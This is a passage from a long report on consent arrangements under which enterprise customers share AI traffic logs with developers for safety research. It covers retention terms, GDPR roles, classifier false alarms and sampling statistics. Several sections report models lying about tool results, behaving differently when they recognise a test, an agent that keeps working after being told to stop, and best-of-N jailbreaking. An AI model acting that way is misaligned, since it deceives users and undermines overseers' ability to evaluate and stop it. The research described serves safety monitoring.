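# Consent Arrangements for Sharing Enterprise AI Traffic with Developers for Safety Research

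## Enterprise traffic, default terms and who can agree to what

A developer, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, builds and serves an AI model and sells access to it in two ways. Individuals chat with the model under consumer terms. Organisations (customers) buy access under business terms, often through an API, which lets their own software send text to the model and receive answers. Enterprise traffic is everything that passes under business terms: prompts, files, answers and the calls a model makes to other software. A log is a stored record of one exchange or a linked series of exchanges in that traffic.

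Some of these logs are useful for safety research because they may show someone trying to misuse a model, a model ignoring its instructions, or a filter blocking a harmless question. By default, developers may do little with enterprise logs beyond running the service and enforcing their own rules. A consent arrangement is an agreement that lets the developer study some of a customer's logs. Drafting one is difficult, partly because the logs are usually about someone other than the company that can sign it.

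### The path of one request

Suppose a developer's customer sells payroll software to small employers and has built in an assistant that runs on the developer's model. The assistant sends 1,000,000 requests a month. In one of them, a clerk at a bakery asks why Maria's take-home pay dropped in March. The clerk is an end user, someone who types into the customer's product. Maria, a baker, is a third party because the request contains her information although she has never opened the software or agreed to anything.

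The clerk types eight words, but the payroll software adds the company's standing instructions and Maria's recent payslips before sending the request to the developer. The request includes her salary, her tax deductions and perhaps her sick leave.

The payroll company holds the first record, presumably a chat history in its product that some of its own staff can read. The developer's tools may add another copy on the company's side. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, the Gemini API can keep logs of requests and responses, private to the customer's project, for up to 55 days by default. Logging is on by default for one kind of call, and for a second kind in projects created since 26 October 2026, so a team can be storing payslips without having decided to. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the documentation for its coding assistant Claude Code, the tool stores session transcripts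 in plain text on the programmer's own machine for 30 days by default.

On the developer's systems, the model generates an answer while automated classifiers check for signs of misuse. Several copies of the data can remain after the answer is sent. Caches, which speed up later requests, are short-lived, with a limit of 24 hours in Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Application state is the data a feature needs to resume where it left off. OpenAI keeps it for 30 days by default on one of its main endpoints, and until the customer deletes it on some others.

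Safety researchers would most like to see the abuse-monitoring logs, which OpenAI generates by default for API use. These logs can hold prompts, answers and classifier outputs, and OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or protection from harm requires it. At a million requests a month, the logs could hold about a million of the payroll company's exchanges on any given day, nearly all of them routine. OpenAI's documentation is clearer about who cannot read this content than about who can. Certain special arrangements exclude human review, which suggests that staff can read content under the standard one.

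Google Cloud is more selective about logging with its ordinary models. It may log a prompt when a classifier detects suspicious activity that needs review. It keeps the prompt for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may assess it. Customers on a Google Cloud Master Agreement, rather than the standard online terms, are exempt by default. For outside models that Google designates "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra, it logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days unless the customer has obtained an exemption. A payroll company that uses Claude Fable 5 through Google Cloud must also let Anthropic have the data for abuse monitoring, so both Google and Anthropic may read it.

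Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its page *How long do you store my organization's data?*, with exceptions for legal duties, policy enforcement and separate agreements. If a classifier flags an exchange as a violation, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. A more technical page, *API and data retention*, says that Anthropic retains no conversation content by default, except for a class of "Covered Models" that require 30-day retention. The two defaults are hard to reconcile, and a customer would want written confirmation of which one applies to its account. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) commits the company to limiting staff to the access their jobs require and binding them to confidentiality.

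The answer goes back to the clerk's screen, and the payroll company may store it too. Maria's pay details can now be in at least two companies' systems, with different readers and deletion dates.

### Three uses of the same log

Suppose another clerk asks the assistant to change the bank details of forty employees before Friday and to skip the usual notification emails. A classifier flags the log as possible payroll fraud. The flag is wrong because the local credit union has closed, and the staff have already had a letter about it.

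Abuse monitoring checks whether this account is being used to steal wages, and leads to a warning, a suspension or no action. Safety researchers would study the same log alongside a few hundred like it to measure how often the classifier mistakes bulk bank changes for theft. The outcome for this particular clerk would not matter to their research. Model training puts the text into a dataset used to change a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody can simply delete the text from the weights afterwards.

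Safety research can turn into training. A researcher who has measured a classifier's error rate will want to reduce it, and the obvious way is to train the classifier on the logs it misclassified. An agreement that permits "safety research" but doesn't mention training therefore leaves open its biggest question, which is whether the developer may train on the customer's logs.

The default business terms of all three developers rule out training on customer data. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company "may not train models on Customer Content". OpenAI has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Google promises not to train or fine-tune any model on Google Cloud customers' data without prior permission or instruction.

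The differences in wording matter for safety work. Read literally, Anthropic's and Google's promises cover every kind of model, including a small classifier used only to detect fraud. Anthropic's Claude Code documentation has a narrower promise about "generative models", which might not include a classifier, but the commercial terms are the contract. OpenAI's restriction covers more than training. According to the clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, OpenAI will not use customer content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees.

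All three developers allow themselves some abuse monitoring by default, subject to the exemptions already described. Their terms barely mention safety research, so it is hard to tell how far they allow it. Google's terms are the most restrictive. On Google Cloud, it keeps ordinary abuse logs "solely" to establish whether a customer broke the rules. Under the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), it logs paid traffic solely to detect and prevent violations and to make disclosures the law requires.

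OpenAI's services agreement lets it use customer content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Measuring a classifier's mistakes arguably counts as preventing abuse, since a classifier that nobody tests won't prevent much. But the measurement is usually meant to improve the classifier, and using customer content to improve the service requires the customer's explicit agreement, so a cautious lawyer would ask for it.

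Anthropic's position is similar. The purposes listed in its data processing addendum include "verifying or maintaining the quality, security, and integrity of the Services". That might cover checking a filter against live traffic, but a general study of how models misbehave would be hard to fit under it. Anthropic's retention article also mentions anonymising an organisation's data for research or statistics, but only ["if permitted in your contract"](S4), which suggests that the default terms don't give that permission.

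These limits don't apply to usage details from the paid Gemini API. Google treats those details, including how often safety filters trigger, as data it handles on its own account and under separate terms. It can therefore count how often its filters fire on payroll traffic, but somebody has to read the text to judge whether the filters were right.

The default terms can also depend on whether the customer pays. If the payroll company's engineers try out an idea on the Gemini API's free quota, Google may use what they send to improve its products, and human reviewers may read it. In the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, the paid-service data terms apply even to free use.

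### The consumer exception

Suppose the bakery's clerk pastes Maria's payslip into a personal Claude account instead of using the assistant. Consumer terms then apply, and they allow more use of data for safety work. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection and enforcement, "including training models for use by our Safeguards team". The user need not have opted in. The privacy-policy clause that ConductAtlas reproduces goes a little further and lets Anthropic use flagged chats for model improvement, even after an opt-out, to "advance AI safety research".

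The same payslip, sent to the same developer, can thus end up in a safety classifier's training data or stay out of it, depending on which account the clerk used. The account determines who is legally responsible for deciding what happens to Maria's data, but she has no say in either case.

### Controller, processor and two kinds of consent

European data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), distinguishes the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the simple version of the example, the payroll company is the controller because it chose to build an assistant and put payslips in the prompt, and the developer is its processor. Anthropic's addendum assigns the roles this way. It allows Anthropic to process the data only on the customer's documented instructions and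 to provide or maintain the service, unless the law requires otherwise. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* assigns the same roles for apps that run on Claude behind the scenes. When a consumer uses Claude directly, Anthropic is the controller.

Payroll is probably more complicated than the simple version. The bakery employs Maria and decides to pay her through this software, so it may well be the controller of her pay records, with the payroll company as its processor and the developer as a further processor. Anthropic's addendum allows for such chains by including the EU's standard clauses for transfers from one processor to another. If that is the arrangement, the payroll company needs the bakery's agreement before it can offer Maria's payslips for research.

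Research may also change the developer's legal role. Under the GDPR, a processor that starts choosing its own purposes for processing data counts as a controller for that processing. A developer that uses payroll logs to study research questions it chose itself is doing roughly that, and would then need its own legal basis.

"Consent" has two meanings in these arrangements. One is authorisation under contract, in which a company agrees to something through an employee with the right role. On Google Cloud, for example, somebody must "consent" to a safety addendum before a project can use Advanced AI models. Google requires that person to hold a particular account permission and to acknowledge having the authority to bind the organisation. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* has a similar rule that only an organisation's owner can turn sharing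 on.

In data protection law, consent must come from the person the data is about. The GDPR requires it to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person can withdraw it later. Maria could consent to a researcher reading her payslip, but neither the bakery nor an administrator at the payroll company could consent for her, whatever permissions the administrator's account has.

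The developers' own terms imply that opting in doesn't itself create permission to share the data. An organisation that opts in to sharing with OpenAI confirms that it has "the appropriate permissions" for OpenAI to use the data, and Google asks for nearly the same confirmation. Neither would need to ask if opting in created those permissions. A reseller's copy of an OpenAI agreement makes the customer responsible for obtaining any necessary consents from end users, which covers the clerk but not Maria, who isn't an end user. Those consents are also for delivering the service, with no mention of research.

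The payroll company does not necessarily need a signature from everyone named on a payslip. Consent is one of six legal bases in the GDPR, and another may fit better because an employee whose boss asks for consent is not in a good position to refuse. Whichever basis applies, an administrator's click is evidence only that the company agreed.

### Is there a channel for safety research alone?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have no publicly known enterprise programme that accepts flagged or borderline logs solely for safety research. A log is borderline if reasonable reviewers could disagree about it or if a classifier scores it near its threshold. Private contracts may include such an arrangement, and several public arrangements come close to one.

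OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system for customers whose prompts and answers OpenAI does not keep. Automated checks look for misuse across related exchanges, and OpenAI's staff receive a limited signal without the text. The customer can then choose to share content to appeal, explain legitimate activity or help investigate verified abuse. If the payroll company wanted to contest a penalty, it could share the log of the forty bank changes this way. OpenAI would receive the log as evidence in one case, with no stated permission to study it afterwards.

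Under the plan in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (September 2026), flags would go to the customer's own staff, who would confirm real misuse and clear false alarms. Researchers need such judgements to measure a classifier's errors, but the announcement includes no option for passing them back to Anthropic for research.

Claude Code already lets users share transcripts without allowing their use for training, so such an arrangement is workable in practice. After a satisfaction survey, a user may agree to upload the session transcript, which Anthropic keeps for up to six months and cannot use to train models. But the stated purpose is to improve Claude Code, and the sample includes only users who happened to see the question and agreed, so it is poorly suited to finding rare misuse.

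By contrast, the broader sharing programmes (OpenAI's opt-in, Google's dataset sharing and the Development Partner Mode in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*) all permit training. OpenAI also excludes Enterprise customers from its input-and-output sharing. A payroll company that wanted to give researchers the forty-account log but keep it out of every training set would have to negotiate its own terms.

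## Deciding whether safety research needs customer traffic

Negotiating such terms takes lawyers' time, and the resulting agreement lets more people read Maria's payslip. The payroll company can reasonably ask what researchers would learn from its logs that they couldn't learn elsewhere, because for some research the logs would add nothing.

A developer can test whether a determined attacker could get past its filters by paying people to try. Anthropic does this with the filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers made about 198,000 attempts on the newest version over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious weakness. Anthropic did not need customer logs to discover an attack on an older version, in which testers scattered a forbidden question across the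 functions of a computer program and had the model piece it together.

Researchers need records of ordinary use to learn what people actually do with a model, because paid attackers show only what people could do. They want to know how often a model misbehaves without provocation, how often a filter blocks legitimate work, what kinds of misuse occur that nobody has written a test for, and whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. At the payroll company, researchers might count how often the assistant invents a tax deduction, or how often a filter stops a clerk who has a good reason to change forty bank accounts.

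### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has measured how well real logs predict misbehaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, deployment simulation, which replays old conversations with a model the company has not yet released.

The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an existing model. They delete everything after each sampled message and have the unreleased model write the next answer. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. Grading models then count each known kind to forecast how often the new model will misbehave in use. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast. The method replaces only one answer per conversation, so it can't capture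 how the user would have reacted. The team tried simulating longer exchanges in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and software removed account identifiers and identifying details before the researchers used the conversations. The graders tracked 20 categories, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results. For GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcome data, although the model was already public by then. The analyses of earlier releases were retrospective.

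A release decision depends partly on whether a given kind of misbehaviour is about to become more or less common. The researchers compared their forecasts with Challenging Prompts, an OpenAI test set of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), against seven (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, so most of the result is retrospective. Three of the test set's six errors were ties on extremist content, where it had recorded a 0% failure rate for every model and so couldn't predict a direction. When the researchers included the categories that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

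The simulation was less successful at forecasting actual rates. Overall, it did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 for the hypothesis that it was better). One reason is that the two models misbehaved about equally often in many categories, where an assumption of no change is hard to beat. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation came closer in eight. Lying about tools, for example, rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000 answers, and the simulation had predicted 198.

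The simulation's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming no change would have given a prediction of 11. Williams and colleagues trace this error, like most of their largest ones, to differences between the test setup and the live product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live product, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

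Calculator hacking is also the study's only evidence that replayed logs can reveal something new. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had been using the method then. But it was fairly common for a behaviour of this kind. With about 700,000 conversations, the GPT-5.4 audit could reliably detect only behaviours that occur in at least 0.003% of answers, or about one in 35,000, and even that assumes it catches everything that appears ten times. If the payroll company shared every request, a month of its traffic would let an audit detect behaviours about that rare. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably never turn up.

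### Tests that look like tests

Real conversations have a clearer advantage when researchers worry that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.38% of production conversations as evaluations, against 98.9–100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations, which included coding benchmarks, a mathematics competition and scenarios meant to tempt a model into scheming. The tests were usually recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the production conversations that GPT-5.2 misclassified did resemble tests, because people were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

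A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment evaluation. These remarks appeared in 0.018% of production conversations and in 1.2–26.8% of the alignment tests. Replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of live traffic on all of the study's measures of test awareness.

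Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. OpenAI writes on its alignment research blog that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an example from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on that model's testing. The outside tester Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo didn't think it had learned much about the model's alignment.

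This is a good argument for using real logs but a weak one for using enterprise logs, because consumer conversations were enough to show the gap and developers already have those. A researcher asking for payroll logs on these grounds would need some reason to think the model behaves differently in payroll work than in chat.

### What the study can show about enterprise logs

Williams and colleagues' main data excludes traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), as well as any conversation with an attached file. The payroll assistant's requests arrive through an API and contain the company's standing instructions and someone's payslips, so the study doesn't cover requests like these. Nobody can use the study's rates to estimate how often the assistant gets a deduction wrong.

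The study indirectly supports enterprise sharing. Its forecasts were better when the replayed conversations resembled the traffic that the new model went on to receive, and a payroll clerk's questions don't much resemble a student's. But the imperfect test setup caused larger errors than the choice of conversations did, so a developer might gain more by fixing its own tools than by collecting more logs. And for a model that changes little, last month's rates are as good a forecast as the simulation, though measuring those rates also requires real traffic.

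Replaying the work of an assistant that uses other software also requires more than logs. If the old model looked up Maria's pay for March and the new one tries to look up her pay for February, the log doesn't contain that figure. The researchers can't connect an unreleased model to the live payroll system to get it, because the model might do the damage they are trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues tested a workaround for this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. They had a second model simulate the results of tool calls, giving it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. Another model then had to pick the real continuation from a real and a simulated one shown side by side. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these resources and 49.5%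 of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI could supply those materials because it owned the code. A payroll company that wanted researchers to replay its logs as realistically would have to share much more than the logs, perhaps including a copy of its database.

### Public chats, employees and invented prompts

WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for letting researchers publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations, from 2023 and 2024, with three GPT-5 models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, which is respectable for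 old chats written for much weaker models. Outsiders can repeat this test without any company's permission.

WildChat's users are not typical, though. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that heavy, skilled users are overrepresented in WildChat. By the end of the period they compared, writing text accounted for 55% of WildChat tasks and 12% of Copilot tasks, while simple factual lookups accounted for 17% of WildChat tasks and 49% of Copilot tasks. They also found many prompts with identical templates, for jobs such as translation, which suggests that some people were using the site as a free API. These prompts may be closer in form to the payroll assistant's traffic than ordinary chats are, because the assistant also wraps every question in the same instructions, but they lack a payroll product's records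 and tools.

Researchers can develop a method on public logs, but the estimates it produces there may be wrong for a particular product. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used WildChat and a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, to measure whether people give up after a model refuses them. Models answer somewhat at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and answer a nearly identical one. Comparing what users did next in each case estimates the effect of the refusal. In seven of the 13 cases with enough data, a refusal lowered the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Even for a single model, GPT-4o, the effect was larger in general traffic than in a sample weighted towards risky prompts. Kireyev concludes that the effect depends on the deployment, so an operator has to measure it on its own logs.

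A developer can also study its own staff's traffic without asking any customer. According to the trade publication IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its employees' coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. Employee use can expose failures that nobody had written a test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, during limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in novel ways. The company paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations.

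Those employees know the models well, and presumably few are trying to commit payroll fraud. Their sessions are good evidence of how a coding agent misbehaves, but they are nearly useless for learning what such fraud looks like or how often a filter interferes with an honest clerk's work.

Invented prompts cost little to produce, needn't contain anyone's personal data, and can work well as training material. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a detector for hacking requests. Much of its training data came from staged sessions in which one model played an attacker and tried to get help from another, and the rest came from vendors and deployment. The detector caught 93.1% of harmful passages in held-out sessions, compared with 72.7% for a general-purpose model that read the text. The team set the detector's alarm threshold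 so that at most 5% of harmless validation sessions would trigger it.

The number of false alarms at the payroll company would depend on what its clerks type, which staged sessions can't show. A 5% rate would mean 50,000 a month, but that figure is meaningless because the team deliberately chose difficult harmless sessions.

*Hardening x402* (2026) states this limit directly: "A synthetic corpus measures what you designed it to measure." The paper uses 2,000 invented messages to test a filter that removes personal data from software agents' payment messages. The team put personal details in 36% of the invented messages, its best estimate of the rate in real traffic. According to the paper, if that estimate is wrong, the filter's accuracy scores won't carry over directly to real traffic.

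### Safety filters on live traffic

False alarms are especially hard to study with substitutes for customer traffic, because a filter's false-alarm rate depends heavily on what people ask. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran its newest weapons filters in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A detector that reads the model's internal activity and uses little compute checked every exchange, and sent about 5.5% of them to a classifier that uses more. The system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, compared with the 0.38% Anthropic had reported for the first version of its filters, published in January 2025.

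The improvement is smaller when the newer design is compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older one. They tuned both filters to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the older design refused 0.073% of queries and the newer one 0.038%. WildChat was therefore a good enough substitute for live traffic to estimate the rough magnitude of refusals, but not to compare the two filters, since the older one refused nearly twice as many live queries.

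At 0.05%, the payroll company would see 500 refusals a month. Its true rate is probably far lower, since few payroll questions relate to nerve agents, and a chemical manufacturer's is probably higher. The rate can vary widely. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the first version, the filters wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam set and 26% in an expert-level one. Larger classifiers generally did better on both sets.

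Google DeepMind found a similar spread in false-alarm rates with detectors for hacking requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 16 detectors on ordinary prompts, many from real user traffic, and on legitimate questions about computer security. The detectors wrongly flagged 0.1–1.9% of the ordinary prompts and 4.7–25.5% of the short security questions. The detector the researchers selected for further work wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts, 6.7% of short security questions and 11.5% of longer security conversations.

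They accepted this trade-off deliberately. When they set the alarm threshold, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a security question. That weighting is sensible for a product with many ordinary users, but it works against a security firm whose staff ask such questions all day. Payroll firms could have the same problem with bulk changes of bank details, which are rare across all traffic but routine for some clerks. A developer could have a low average false-alarm rate and still block a large share of these changes, and it wouldn't know unless somebody looked at payroll traffic.

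The form of the traffic, such as prompt length, can matter as much as its subject. One of the Gemini detectors, trained only on short prompts, missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of attacks inside very long prompts. The team discovered this with artificial long prompts, without using customer logs, but they first had to think of testing length. With real logs, researchers can find such a weakness without having guessed it.

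Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic data and suggest that training on data closer to production traffic could improve them. However, Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit training on customer content.

### A month of payroll requests

To estimate how many logs a researcher would need, suppose that 100 of the payroll company's 1,000,000 monthly requests are harmful, and that the classifier detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

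| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | about 1,090 | about 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless requests, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 10,000 to one, so only about 8% of the flagged logs are harmful.

Reviewers who read all 1,090 flagged logs will learn how many false alarms there were and what set them off. The developer can count the total number of requests without reading any of them, and dividing by that total gives the false-alarm rate. But the 10 harmful requests that got through are somewhere in the other 998,910 logs, at a rate of about one in 100,000. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, reviewers need a random sample of n unflagged logs, where

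1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n = 0.95

Reviewers would need to read about 300,000 logs, or about 259,000 if the month contains exactly ten misses and nobody reads the same log twice. At a minute per log, reading 300,000 logs would take 5,000 hours, which is more than two people work in a year.

Even if reviewers find a miss, they still can't estimate the classifier's detection rate precisely. A sample of 300,000 would contain three misses on average. If reviewers found three, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2 to 29 misses in the whole month, or a detection rate of about 75% to 98%.

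A model can do most of the reading, but it will make mistakes. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless logs, it will produce about 300 false positives along with the three real misses, and a person can check those in a day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform that takes daily samples of what its users see. When 0.1% of views go to content that breaks a rule, about half the detections from a labelling model with a 0.1% false-positive rate are false. Misses at the payroll company are a hundred times rarer than that, so the model's count is unreliable until people have checked it. A labelling model that resembles the classifier may also overlook the same frauds.

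Pinterest gets more information from each sample by drawing risky items more often. Each item j has a weight w_j, roughly its view count times a risk score, and its chance of selection in each draw is p_j = w_j / Σw. The system divides each item's contribution to the final estimate by p_j so that oversampling risky items doesn't inflate the result. Every weight includes a small constant, so even the safest-looking item can be selected.

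The payroll company could do something similar with the classifier's scores. If eight of the ten missed frauds were among the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged logs, reviewers who read only those logs would find all eight for a thirtieth of the effort. These are borderline logs, so a programme that accepts them would find many more frauds in the same reading time. The other two frauds, which scored as ordinary, would still be very hard to find, because reading another 10,000 logs drawn at random from the rest would give about a 2% chance of catching either. Williams and colleagues propose the same kind of weighted sampling for rare failures, and OpenAI has a method called LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth evaluating.

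### If customers share only flagged logs

A programme limited to flagged logs is the easiest kind to agree to, because it would take about 1,090 of the payroll company's logs a month instead of hundreds of thousands, and there is an obvious reason to look at each one. However, researchers with only those logs could not tell a good classifier from a very bad one.

If the payroll company actually received 1,000 harmful requests a month and the classifier caught only 9% of them, it would flag 90 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. It flags the same numbers when there are 100 harmful requests and it catches 90%. No one could tell the two situations apart from the number of flagged logs or the share that turn out to be harmful.

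Medical researchers call this verification bias. A man usually has a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a blood test shows that his PSA level is above some threshold, so doctors know little about cancer in men below it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, checking only the positive results makes a test look better than it is at catching disease and worse than it is at clearing healthy people. Both errors are extreme in the flagged payroll logs. Judged on those logs alone, the classifier appears to catch every fraud (90 out of 90) and never clear an honest clerk.

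*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports that, in simulations, statistical corrections for this bias fail when a test misses few cases. Ten misses in a million requests is well within the range where these corrections fail. Pinterest's reweighting doesn't help either, because it requires every item to have some chance of being selected, and a programme that shares only flagged logs never selects unflagged ones.

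This gap matters most for new kinds of misuse. A classifier is most likely to catch fraud that resembles the examples in its training data, so a new scheme is more likely to be among the 10 misses than among the 90 hits. Even if the agreement allowed retraining on the flagged logs, doing so would probably reduce false alarms but barely change how much misuse the classifier misses.

OpenAI's study suggests that selecting traffic for past problems may make predictions less accurate. Challenging Prompts also consists of real traffic, but OpenAI chose it because it had caused trouble, much as a flagged-only programme would. It correctly predicted the direction of change in seven of 13 cases, about as good as chance, while the random sample did so in 12. The two methods differ in other ways, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

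Flagged logs are still the right material for research on false alarms, the errors customers have most reason to complain about. The developer should record the total number of requests and the threshold in force alongside the logs. Otherwise, a mid-month change of threshold could look like a change in the clerks' behaviour. The flags should also come from all of the customer's traffic or a random sample of it. If customers send only the logs they want to contest, the false-alarm rate will look worse than it is. Customers who volunteer may also differ from those who don't, because they have different things to gain.

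Research on misses needs some random unflagged logs, which are the hardest to ask for because nearly all of them are ordinary payslips. One company could hardly justify handing over 300,000 a month so that researchers might find three frauds. Thirty companies could share 10,000 each, but the average detection rate might hide a very poor rate for one product. A company could also search its own logs and share only the counts and the confirmed misses.

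A smaller sample can still rule out the worst case. If reviewers read 30,000 random unflagged logs from the payroll company, they would most likely find no harmful requests. They could then say with 95% confidence that the classifier misses fewer than about 100 harmful requests a month, and so catches at least 47% of the total. If it caught only 9% of harmful requests, the sample would contain about 27 of them.

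## Choosing where logs are kept and for how long

Reviewers can draw a sample of 30,000 unflagged logs only if somebody has kept them. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer processes the clerk's question and Maria's payslips, returns an answer, and then discards all the text. Many banks, hospitals and law firms want this, but it removes the copy that a safety researcher would ask for.

### What zero data retention discards

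OpenAI offers API customers two controls over its abuse-monitoring logs, both of which require its approval. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and answers out of those logs but lets features store what they need to resume a task. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) also keeps prompts and answers out of the logs, and it turns off storage on OpenAI's two main endpoints (the addresses to which a customer's software sends requests), even if a request specifies storage.

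ZDR does not cover some features, including uploaded files, batch jobs and saved conversations, and OpenAI may keep their contents until the customer deletes them. If the payroll company uploaded a year of payslips for its assistant to search, the file would stay on OpenAI's servers despite the account's ZDR setting. Even the endpoints that ZDR covers can hold, for up to 24 hours, an encrypted cache of the numbers the model computed from a prompt.

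Anthropic also grants ZDR only to enterprise API customers it approves. The arrangement covers the API and products that use the organisation's API key, such as Claude Code. It doesn't cover beta products or Claude for Work, the chat product for businesses, unless Anthropic and the customer agree otherwise. Here too, uploaded files remain stored until the customer deletes them.

Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for ZDR customers, so that it can enforce its usage policy. It could therefore hold a result marking the request to change forty bank accounts as likely fraud, without the text that would show the result was wrong. It may also store the text "where needed to comply with law or combat misuse". Its article on ZDR gives no time limit for this storage, so a customer who needs one has to ask for it.

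OpenAI's standing exception is narrower. Whatever the customer's retention setting, OpenAI keeps any image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material and has a person review it, because US law requires the company to report apparent material of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company made 126,597 such reports between January and June 2026. The figure doesn't separate business customers from consumers.

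OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for a particular model in two ways, after giving written notice. Under Safety Retention, it can keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff can read that content. OpenAI may impose Safety Retention if "reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk activity". Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps content encrypted on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI's documentation lists no required reason for imposing Private Retention.

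A customer's choice of where to store data can also leave it with fewer logs, even if secrecy isn't the aim. OpenAI stores a customer's data in Europe only if the customer has ZDR, Modified Abuse Monitoring or one of the two retention arrangements just described. A European payroll company that only wants its data kept nearby may therefore have no ordinary abuse-monitoring logs to share for research.

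### Attacks that no single request reveals

Developers want to keep logs because some attacks are visible only across several of them. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this as a reason for retention, along with espionage and data-extortion campaigns. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

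OpenAI makes the same argument about people who probe its safeguards repeatedly or coordinate across accounts. It also gives the example of an agent that keeps working after being told to stop, which a filter can't detect without access to the instruction.

Weak evidence can add up across requests. Suppose that a thief controls one payroll account in 10,000, and that a request to change bank details without notifying the employee is five times as likely to come from a thief as from an honest clerk. After n such requests from one account,

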